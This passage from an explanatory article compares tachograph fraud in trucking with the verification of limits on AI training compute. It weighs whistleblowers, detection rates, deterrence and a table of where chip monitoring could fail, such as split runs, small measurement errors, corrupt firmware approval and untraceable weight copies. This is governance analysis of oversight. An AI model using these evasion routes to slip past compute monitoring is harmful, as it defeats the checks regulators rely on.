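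Large projects also involve more people who might talk. A driver and an employer can agree on a fraud in the cab, whereas Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. One driver's refusal to use a magnet led a Dutch union to make the practice public. A programme to protect and reward whistleblowers would need no new chips, and Baker and colleagues think it could be among the first methods ready. It may become less useful as AI does more of the work and fewer employees need to know about a project. A state could also limit a secret run to a small group that it watches closely.

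### How much does a missed violation matter?

A detection rate that is high enough for tachograph fraud could be too low for AI chips. Tachograph fraud consists of many small offences, so catching 300 of 1,000 cheating drivers makes the roads somewhat safer, and some of the other 700 may stop for fear of being next. But if inspectors catch two of three hidden training runs, the third could still produce the model that the rules were meant to prevent.

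Late discovery may still deter a haulier from cheating again, but it can't undo a completed training run. Anyone who has the finished weights can copy them without leaving a trace and run the model on far fewer chips than training needed. Shavit proposes setting the alarm at a fraction of the forbidden amount of compute and inspecting chips continuously, so that inspectors might find a run before it ends.

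Deterrence could still work if the penalty were large enough. In the model that Cankaya uses, cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 25% chance of detection, that loss must be more than four times the expected gain. A driver with a magnet might gain €160 a night. A company that expected a hidden model to put it ahead of all its competitors could expect to gain billions, and perhaps no fine would deter a government that saw the model as vital to its security.

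### Feature by feature

| Tachograph feature | What happened | Chip counterpart | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record from one sensor | Magnets produced false records with valid signatures | Log of operations, memory contents or traffic | Strong: no signature can correct a false measurement |
| Second motion source | It can expose large differences in speed but misses small ones | Power sensors and network taps | Moderate: the principle holds, but small errors can hide a large training run |
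| Odometer gaps and missing records | Gaps revealed hidden trips, but a court ruling reduced the penalty for missing discs | Missing fingerprints and missing chips | Strong for chips in the directory, weak for undeclared sites |
| Approved workshops | Some helped hauliers cheat and sealed the evidence in | Chipmakers and those who approve firmware | Moderate: chips need fewer repairs, but one corrupt approval can affect them all |
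| Type-approval | It set common standards, but approved models still had flaws | Certification of the log's hardware and firmware | Strong among countries that trust one another, weak between rivals |
| Gradual replacement | Known weaknesses stayed in use for years | Old chips and flaws in the hardware | Strong for hardware, weaker for firmware |
| Radio query | Inspectors can screen many trucks, but nobody has published a hit rate | Remote status report | Moderate: it could guide inspectors but not replace random visits |
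| Roadside stops | Police found cheats without advance notice | Visits to data centres | Weak: access needs consent, though there are fewer sites |
| Limits on driving hours | The main limits have stayed the same since 2006 | Limits on training computation | Weak: the limits become outdated and runs are easy to divide |
| Fines after the offence | They deter occasional cheating better than habitual cheating | Penalties after a hidden run | Weak: the gain may be enormous and nobody can recall a copied model |
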